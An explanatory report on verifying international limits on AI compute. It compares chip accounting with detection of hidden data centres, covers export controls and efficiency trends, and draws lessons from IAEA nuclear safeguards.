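# Finding data centres or counting chips: which layer carries compute verification

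## AI chips, data centres and what verification has to show

Compute verification means checking compliance with rules on the large amounts of computing power, or compute, used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A government might want it before signing a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, because a country that keeps to the cap while a rival secretly ignores it may end up worse off than if it had never signed. No international system of this kind exists yet. Proposals for one rely on the fact that the largest AI models need thousands of specialised processors, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool. A verifier can therefore try to count the processors from the factory onward and track where they are, or look for the data centres that house them.

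### Chips and what they need around them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, descended from video-game hardware) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training.

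Frontier training needs far more computation than one chip can deliver. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 operations. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If an H100 delivers 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years. Five thousand of them would need about two months.

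Chips that train one model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers normally put them close to each other. A typical server holds eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. Racks hold the servers, and fast cables and switches join the racks. Nearly all the electricity the site uses becomes heat, so it also needs cooling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite a figure of 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water per megawatt-hour for evaporative cooling, though an operator can use chillers instead, which use more electricity. They also point out that large AI data centres often have their own electrical substations or sit beside power plants. A big cluster of chips is therefore an industrial site, although an owner can spread chips over several smaller sites, and low-communication training (training one model across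 separate sites that exchange data rarely) makes this less of a handicap than it used to be.

### From chips to megawatts

Chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. A chip that does the relevant arithmetic twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is rough, since the ratio between two chips depends on the number format and on whether arithmetic or memory limits the task, but it is good enough for adding up different kinds of chips.

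A server draws roughly 1.2 kilowatts for each H100 it contains, of which the chip itself accounts for up to 0.7 kW. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its eight-chip H100 server, or just under 1.3 kW per chip, but servers usually run below their maximum. Five thousand H100s therefore draw about 6 megawatts. Cooling and power-conversion losses add perhaps 10% to 40%, depending on the climate and the building's design.

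Newer chips draw more power each but less for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's Blackwell generation succeeded the H100's. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per chip. Each chip does roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so the rack draws about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e).

| Computing power | Draw if built from H100s | Draw if built from Blackwell racks |
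|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1.2 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 5,000 H100e | 6 MW | 3.5 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 120 MW | 70 MW |

As the last column shows, the same computing power now takes about 40% less electricity than it did one chip generation earlier, which makes hidden data centres harder to find. Later generations will presumably take less again. A search that reliably finds every 6 MW site would once have caught a site with 5,000 H100e, but would now miss anything below roughly 8,500. Chip counts need adjusting too, because a limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with every faster model unless the verifier weights the chips by speed.

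Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" compute use as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months, whatever counts as high-end at the time, so their definition isn't tied to any particular chip. They also doubt that any regime can prevent violations of a fixed size forever, because chips get faster and more plentiful while training methods get more efficient. In their view, verification covers the models at or near the frontier and gives everyone else time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

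### What a verifier has to show

Wasil and colleagues use "verify" narrowly, to mean being able to detect non-compliance with an agreement. Punishing the violator is a separate task. They add that verification should be very likely to detect a violation, and should do so before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

Most proposals begin with declarations, in which owners of large amounts of compute report what they have and what they do with it. The verifier then has to establish both correctness, meaning that what the owners declared is true, and completeness, meaning that they declared everything. Baker and colleagues take these terms from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Completeness is much harder to establish, because an inspector can visit a declared site but has no address for an undeclared one.

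Large-scale AI needs data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity as well as chips. Baker and colleagues compare these resources on how specialised they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Algorithms are fairly specialised but fit on a small drive. Electricity leaves large physical traces but has many other uses. Verification is built on high-end chips because they do reasonably well on both counts, so a verifier can track them without prying into much else.

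Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four parts. Two concern declared activity: whether the owner ran the work it described, and whether that work complied with the rules. The other two concern undeclared activity.

- **Unreported use of known clusters.** The verifier knows about the chips, but the owner runs something on them that it has not reported.
- **Hidden clusters.** The verifier does not know that the owner has these chips at all, or does not know where they are.

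A cluster here is the computing equipment, and a data centre is the building around it. Baker and colleagues count chips scattered over many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. They also allow for a hidden cluster inside a data centre already on the verifier's list, as well as one standing on its own. A satellite search for unknown sites will therefore miss an extra hall of undeclared chips at a known site.

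How much of this a regime needs depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues argue that to enforce a cap on how much compute anyone may own, a verifier can ask for declarations of ownership and then only has to rule out hidden clusters, regardless of what the chips compute. A rule against training certain kinds of model is much harder to verify, because someone could break it using a fully declared cluster. Declarations of ownership are also easier to ask for than declarations of workloads, which would expose a company's algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A list of sites and chips is less directly useful to a competitor.

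Chip accounting and facility detection are both meant to rule out hidden clusters. Chip accounting means keeping a verified count of AI chips and their locations, from production to disposal. It usually relies on a chip registry, which records each chip's owner and location. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier checks random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful for this but not strictly necessary. Facility detection means finding undeclared data centres from outside, through satellite imagery, heat, power supply, construction work or other traces. Other sources, such as whistleblowers and espionage, can also help reveal hidden clusters and can support either approach.

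Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean accounting for the operations or chip-hours that known chips perform, which is different from counting the chips. For example, a declared cluster of 10,000 chips, all registered and present, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. If the owner's declared work explains only 6 million, then 1.2 million are unaccounted for, the equivalent of nearly 1,700 chips running all month. The chips may have sat idle for those hours, or they may have trained something. The proposed check is to place sensors on the equipment, for example to measure its power draw, and compare the readings with the declared work. A verifier with a perfect chip count could still fail to account for what the chips did, and even complete compute accounting at every known site could miss a hidden cluster elsewhere. From here on, "chip accounting" refers to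 accounting for the chips themselves.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Researchers have described many possible limits, including ceilings on the number of operations in a training run, caps on data centre capacity, licences for large runs, and halts when a model poses risks that nobody can manage. No treaty in force provides for verifying compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort, which in one of their schemes includes installing special-purpose hardware at the sites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Western and Chinese researchers, are more reserved in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for further research and testing before the two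 countries can settle on practical arrangements.

Nothing the United States and China have reportedly agreed so far limits anyone's compute or lets anyone check it. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After their September summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In November, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the same meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that could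 constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

US export controls are the main practical trial of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and keeps adjusting the rules. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and AsiaOne reports that it has drawn few Chinese orders. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, so it counts as about one H100e. Under US conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and licence applicants must list remote users from China and several other countries.

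A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presents this as a way around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 0.9 MW, well below the thousands of chips Baker and colleagues have in mind. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia,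 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which means moving chips away from the declared buyer, place or use.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to confirm where exported AI chips are. Negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill. The options include on-site audits and location attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographically signed evidence of roughly where it is. The chip industry's main US association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman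 (2026) expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

Export controls test only part of what verifying a treaty would require. One country imposes them on others, and they cover chips sold to foreign buyers but don't produce a count of the chips inside the United States or of those that Chinese firms make for themselves. A verifier of a mutual limit would need to count all of these. Still, the controls test the basic tasks of chip accounting (knowing who bought a chip, where it went and whether it is still there) against people with money and a motive to defeat them.

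If a verifier had every AI chip in the world in its registry, with a confirmed location for each, a secret data centre would have no AI chips to install. Would finding data centres still matter?

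## What makes one layer of verification binding

A perfect chip registry or a perfect search for data centres would leave little need for the other, but any real regime will have gaps in both. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement needs to know how large a secret project could evade both the registry and the search.

### The smaller of two quantities

A hidden project needs AI chips that the verifier has not counted, which make up its covert stock. It also needs somewhere to house, power and cool them unseen, and the number of chips it can run this way is its hidden capacity. Chips with nowhere to run just sit in a warehouse, and an empty hidden building trains nothing. So, roughly:

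largest hidden project likely to go unnoticed = the smaller of covert stock and hidden capacity

Chip accounting limits the covert stock of chips, and facility detection limits the hidden data-centre capacity. The binding layer is the one that sets the smaller of these two quantities, so improving the other layer changes little. The term comes from optimisation, where a constraint binds if relaxing it would change the best result available.

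Suppose an evader can hide 200 MW of server power. At 1.2 kW per chip, that is enough for about 167,000 H100s.

| Covert stock | Hidden capacity | Largest hidden project | Binding layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100s | 167,000 H100s | 167,000 H100s | Facility detection |
| 50,000 H100s | 167,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s | Chip accounting |

In the first case, halving the covert stock to 250,000 chips through better chip accounting would leave the project the same size, while halving the hidden power through a better search would cut it to 83,000 chips. In the second case, the project needs only 60 MW, so halving the hidden power to 100 MW would not shrink it, but every chip the verifier traces would. A covert stock in the hundreds of thousands is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China through 2025, though a treaty verifier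 might well know about some of those.

The type of chip can change which layer binds. An evader with 250,000 H100e and 200 MW of hidden power would run out of power first if the chips were H100s, which would need 300 MW. Blackwell racks draw about 0.7 kW per H100e, so the same computing capacity would need only 175 MW, and the evader would run out of chips first.

Hidden capacity also depends on whether an evader can use several sites for one training run. If a run had to fit in one building, only the largest hidden building would count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They suppose the split might add 30% to the cost, which a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford. They expect such training to become feasible, in which case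 hidden capacity is the sum of many 6 MW sites, plus any spare room at declared sites.

Baker and colleagues use the word "layer" differently, to mean a set of mechanisms that could verify compliance on its own. They describe six, including security features built into chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. Chip accounting and facility detection are narrower, since each limits one thing that a hidden project needs. A whistleblower could expose a project whichever of the two is binding, so the true ceiling may be lower than the formula gives.

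### Hard cases for the definition

The formula assumes that each layer misses every project below a certain size and catches every larger one. In practice, the verifier has some chance of noticing a project of any size, so "likely to go unnoticed" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a probability.

Suppose an evader will go ahead with a project only if it has at least a 50% chance of staying hidden, and that a project with 100,000 chips has a 70% chance of getting past each layer, the chip count and the search for facilities. If the two chances are independent, the project has a 49% chance of getting past both, so the evader drops it. With only one layer in place, the evader would have gone ahead. When the layers are this evenly matched, neither is binding, and improving either one helps. Treating one layer as binding works much better when the two limits are far apart. If a search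 has only a 2% chance of finding a project that the chip count already constrains, doubling the search's sensitivity raises that chance to 4%, which will hardly change an evader's plans.

Each layer can also provide leads for the other. If an audit finds 40,000 H100s missing, analysts can look for about 48 MW of unexplained power use and use the chips' last known owner to decide where to start. If analysts find a suspicious building, inspectors have a reason to recount the chips of the companies connected with it. Improving the non-binding layer can therefore strengthen the binding one, provided that the people running the two share their leads and can act on them quickly.

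A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't limit the misuse of declared chips, because this requires no covert stock or hidden capacity. If a country had declared two million H100e and its companies could misreport what 2% of them were doing, the companies would have 40,000 H100e for forbidden work, nearly as many as the 50,000 in the second case above. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers can get around essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors, which can include registered chips.

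The remedy is workload verification, which checks what known chips compute. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) considers the technical tools unready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors, satellites and similar means. Hidden projects would then be the main remaining worry, and the smaller-of-two formula would describe most of the problem, rather than only part of it as it does when declared sites keep running.

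Finally, whether a state attempts a violation depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose it gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it is caught, and it believes the chance of being caught is *p*. It expects a net gain if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). To deter the state, *p* must therefore be at least 50% if the loss equals the gain, 25% if the loss is three times the gain, and 75% if the loss is a third of the gain.

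Since *p* is the evader's own estimate, a mediocre search that evaders fear may deter them better than an excellent one that nobody knows about. The layer an evader believes is binding can also differ from the one that actually is. A state that wrongly thinks the registry has many gaps may start a project and get caught, so verification detects the project without having deterred it.

### How many chips matter

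Whether a ceiling of 50,000 hidden chips is reassuring or alarming depends on what those chips could train. A common yardstick is a training run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 2.9 million H100-days at 40% of the chips' peak speed.

That is 30,000 H100s running for about 96 days and drawing 36 MW. The 50,000 chips in the second case would finish in 58 days and the 167,000 in the first case in 17, which leaves the verifier little time to notice the run itself. About 8,000 H100s could also do the same run in a year.

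To rule out a hidden run of this size within about three months, a verifier therefore needs to push only one of the two quantities below 30,000 chips. If the covert stock is certainly below 30,000, more hidden power does not help the evader. In both worked cases even the smaller quantity is above 30,000, so the regime fails by this standard, although one of its layers does far better than the other.

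But 10^26 operations may be too high a threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The totals include the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

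When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI bill, it called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers because, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, the higher threshold misses some capable models (reported by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). At the lower threshold, a verifier has to look for 3,000 H100s running for 96 days on 3.6 MW. An evader with 50,000 hidden chips could do 16 such runs at once.

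Both figures assume that the evader trains a model from scratch. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a potentially dangerous model can already be downloaded, the risk may come from adapting or simply running it, and both can take much less compute than the original training. In that case, no realistic chip count or search for buildings would be sensitive enough to detect this.

### Why the threshold keeps falling

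Training methods improve, so reaching a given level of capability takes fewer operations each year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the number falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about six. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

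Here is what those rates would do to the run that now takes 30,000 H100s and 96 days, if the evader keeps to the same schedule and the same type of chip:

| Years from now | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 H100s, 36 MW | 30,000 H100s, 36 MW |
| 1 | 10,000 H100s, 12 MW | 5,000 H100s, 6 MW |
| 2 | 3,300 H100s, 4 MW | 830 H100s, 1 MW |

These rates are contested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes three estimates that compute needs halve every six to eight months, arguing that they measure quite different things and that the two about training are misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a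 factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. A small hidden project might therefore gain less than the table implies. But a run of 10^25 operations is already large in that example, so this offers little reassurance to a verifier worried about runs of that size.

Even at the slower rate, both layers have to become nine times more sensitive in two years. For chip accounting, the relevant measure is the share of all chips that can go missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about two million H100e. A limit of 30,000 is 1.5% of that total, and a decent inventory might keep its error below that. A limit of 3,300 would be less than 0.2%, and that share shrinks as factories make more chips.

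Better algorithms have reduced what facility detection must find from a 36 MW industrial site to 4 MW, which an evader might split between several buildings. Newer chips reduce it further. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year in computing per watt, which would bring the 4 MW down to about 1.6 MW for an evader who could get the latest chips. Counting chips instead doesn't help much, because the same improvement in algorithms has also reduced the number of chips an evader needs.

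An evader can benefit just by waiting. A covert stock of 3,300 H100s that the verifier reasonably ignored when the agreement began could, two years later, train a model that once required 30,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start.

How much this matters depends on whether the rule concerns a fixed level of capability or the frontier. Actors with the most compute can use better algorithms too, and they may stay ahead of a small hidden project. Scher and Thiergart allow that watching the actors with large amounts of compute may be enough if only the most capable models of the day are a concern. A pause weakens that argument, because the declared developers stop advancing while a hidden project catches up.

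Anthropic's disclosure prompted a dispute about this on the forum LessWrong. It concerned Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, understood the plan to rely on monitoring every cluster big enough to use the published algorithms, and called the figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements based on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 operations. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10^26, or the same 2.9 million H100-days. Another participant concluded that covert projects are easier than the plan's designers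 had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

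## Nuclear safeguards: declared material and undeclared facilities

Nuclear safeguards are the closest existing example of verification that uses both layers. They operate on a large scale, as the title of Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* indicates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has accounted for declared uranium and plutonium for more than half a century. Since the 1990s it has also tried to establish that states have no secret nuclear sites, but so far the accounting has worked much better than the search.

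### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Inspectors divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator takes stock at intervals, typically once a year, and inspectors check the result. The IAEA's safeguards glossary compares what should be there with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

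Receipts here include anything produced on site, and shipments include measured waste. A store that opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg should hold 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a 3 kg difference is alarming depends on the material's form. Sealed fuel assemblies are individually identifiable items, so the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Liquids, gases and powders are bulk material, which operators have to weigh and sample. Measurements are never exact and some material sticks to the pipes, so a difference is normal and can be negative.

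The agency therefore needs to decide how large a loss matters. Its yardstick is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets timeliness goals, which depend on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the standard goals:

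| Material | Significant quantity | Detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and "highly enriched" means that it makes up at least 20% of the uranium.

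### A large plant and a 1% error

These goals are hard to meet at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, call Rokkasho the largest challenge the IAEA had faced by then.

Eight kilograms is only about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through Rokkasho in a year, while measurement errors at such plants are around 1%. Lyman cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows how large a loss must be for inspectors to detect it reliably. Miller's figures imply a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year, so a 1% error gives a standard deviation of 75 kg. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations,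 or about 123 kg. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm, which brings it to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

Monthly inventories lower the threshold to about 20 kg by the same formula, but that is still two and a half significant quantities, and a loss spread thinly over the year would be hard to see in any single month. The threshold also depends on the size of the plant. Japan's much smaller Tokai plant separated 259 kg in 2004, according to CNIC's *Data*, an article on Japan's plutonium stocks. A 1% error there gives a threshold of about 8.5 kg a year, which is close to the goal, while the same error rate at a large plant can hide dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium.

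Rokkasho is still a partly hypothetical example, because Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). But large discrepancies have occurred elsewhere. A leak at Britain's Thorp plant, discovered in 2005, let about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities, escape from the pipework. Nobody had stolen anything, and the safeguards department found the problem before the plant's safety systems detected it. Even so, the accounts took about eight months to show that something was wrong, far longer than the one-month goal allows.

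Besides the balance, inspectors use cameras, tamper-evident seals and instruments that follow the liquid from tank to tank. Ehinger and Johnson mainly advise planning this equipment along with the plant. The IAEA had little say in the design of the Tokai plant, and it concluded that fitting an acceptable automatic sampling system afterwards would be too intrusive and expensive. Companies are now building AI data centres without any agreed verification equipment, so a future verifier may face the same problem if it needs sensors inside them.

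### Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol

This accounting does not find material or plants that a state never declared. The IAEA's standard arrangement, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, follows a 1971 template. It covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors concentrated on declared sites.

Iraq's declared material passed inspection while the country ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the declared facilities. Inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Rafael Grossi, who later became the IAEA's director general, compared Iraq's importance for safeguards to Chernobyl's for nuclear safety.

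*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations of why the negotiators left this gap. The negotiators thought that national intelligence agencies would spot and report secret plants, and that most states would find a complete fuel cycle too difficult to build. They also considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable and knew of no good way to find hidden sites. An AI agreement that counted declared chips and relied on spy satellites to find the rest would depend on the first of these assumptions again.

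In 1993, the IAEA began a reform programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an add-on that each state has to accept separately. A state that accepts it must report much more, including non-nuclear buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, and factories that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, for example by wiping surfaces for particles of uranium.

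The agency also began to base its conclusions on a country's nuclear activities as a whole, under its state-level concept. Analysts map the plausible routes to one significant quantity of nuclear material. One route might start with declared spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then focus their effort where it would block such routes. A verifier of AI chips could do the same, because building a hidden cluster also takes a sequence of steps, some of which may take place at declared factories or data centres.

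If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Reaching that conclusion often takes years. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 72 of them and was still evaluating the other 60, according to figures from Hiroshima for Peace. For another 45 states without the Protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

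### First declarations and later discoveries

When a state joins the system late, inspectors have to check material it accumulated before they began counting. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium from a plant that had run for years without safeguards. In 1993, it revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors used the plant's old operating records to estimate how much uranium it could have produced and compared this with the declaration. The figures did not match at first, but after further work the agency judged the declared amount consistent with past production.

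South Africa cooperated, which made the reconstruction much easier. When inspectors checked North Korea's first declaration, they found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, which started a long and unsuccessful diplomatic effort to stop its weapons programme. Verifiers of a chip agreement would also have to reconstruct past production to account for chips sold before the agreement, but they would have to use sales and factory records, with no radioactive residue to test.

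Most of the undeclared sites that later came to light were found through intelligence work. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and Western agencies told the IAEA only afterwards that it had been a secret reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that this was "very likely" true. One clue was a purchase of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran told the IAEA about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had already found it.

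Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the war. Its routine procedures did not provide the first lead in any of the four. The agency might have done better by searching independently, but it lacks the tools to do so. The Additional Protocol allows for sampling air, water and soil over wide areas, but Göttsche and Glaser (2021) write in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA doesn't use this method and would first need its board's approval. They cite an earlier feasibility study that found secret reprocessing relatively easy to detect this way and centrifuge plants the hardest.

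### How good the track record is

Baker reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties, and bans on nuclear testing. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure as of 2023, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Yet Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Material accounting could have deterred diversion and pushed states towards secret sites, though some may have wanted plants of their own anyway.

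The good record of the stronger system, the Additional Protocol, is weak evidence. The Protocol had been in use for only about 25 years, and Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors did detect undeclared activities there. Samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The Protocol is also voluntary, and states with something to hide are presumably less likely to accept it. And programmes that stayed secret wouldn't appear in the record. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, since states usually want others to know about their weapons and new governments often reveal what old ones hid.

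Baker draws a cautiously optimistic lesson for AI, which is to start with an incomplete system that is easy to strengthen and to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing what they compute. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. But the IAEA needed 26 years to get from the 1971 template to the Additional Protocol, and it took the shock of Iraq to prompt the change. An AI verifier would have far less time, because each year fewer chips are enough to matter.

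### Proving a negative

The broader conclusion rests on finding no sign of a violation, which is weaker than showing that there is none. How much doubt to accept is partly a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, describes the 1963 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government thought it could accept, rather than coming from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

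Daley expects AI verification to be harder because its problems make each other worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI analysis doesn't resolve this, since it helps inspectors detect violations but also infer things they were never meant to learn. Daley also doubts that the strategic logic of nuclear treaties applies to AI. Some of those treaties depended on both sides accepting parity, but a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give it up.

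Secrecy is probably less of a problem for counting chips than for checking what they compute. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. A list of data centres seems no more sensitive than those locations. Daley's point about a permanent lead is harder to answer, and better verification would not fix it.

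### How far chips resemble plutonium

AI chips can be counted individually, so the Rokkasho problem largely disappears. If a data centre's records list 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, the operator has to account for the missing ten. Inspectors still have to guard against fake chips and chips borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. Both problems have nuclear equivalents, and random sampling and seals help with them. Clerical errors would remain, as chips fail, go back to the manufacturer or change owners. For a country with two million H100e, a 1% error in the records would be 20,000 H100e. That is below the 30,000 needed for the previous section's example run, but far above the 3,300 that might be enough two years later.

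The physics of nuclear weapons also gives the IAEA a fairly stable target. Critics quoted by Baker think the agency's significant quantities are two to eight times too large, but 8 kg of plutonium is no more dangerous today than it was in 1971. A chip verifier would have to keep lowering its equivalent threshold.

Chips lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium does, which partly helps the verifier. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an error in a country's first declaration matters indefinitely, whereas chips break down and newer ones outclass them within a few years. Baker even suggests that a regime could store old chips until they are obsolete instead of monitoring their destruction. This makes sense if the concern is who leads at the frontier, but less sense if the concern is a fixed level of capability, which old chips can reach more easily as algorithms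 improve.

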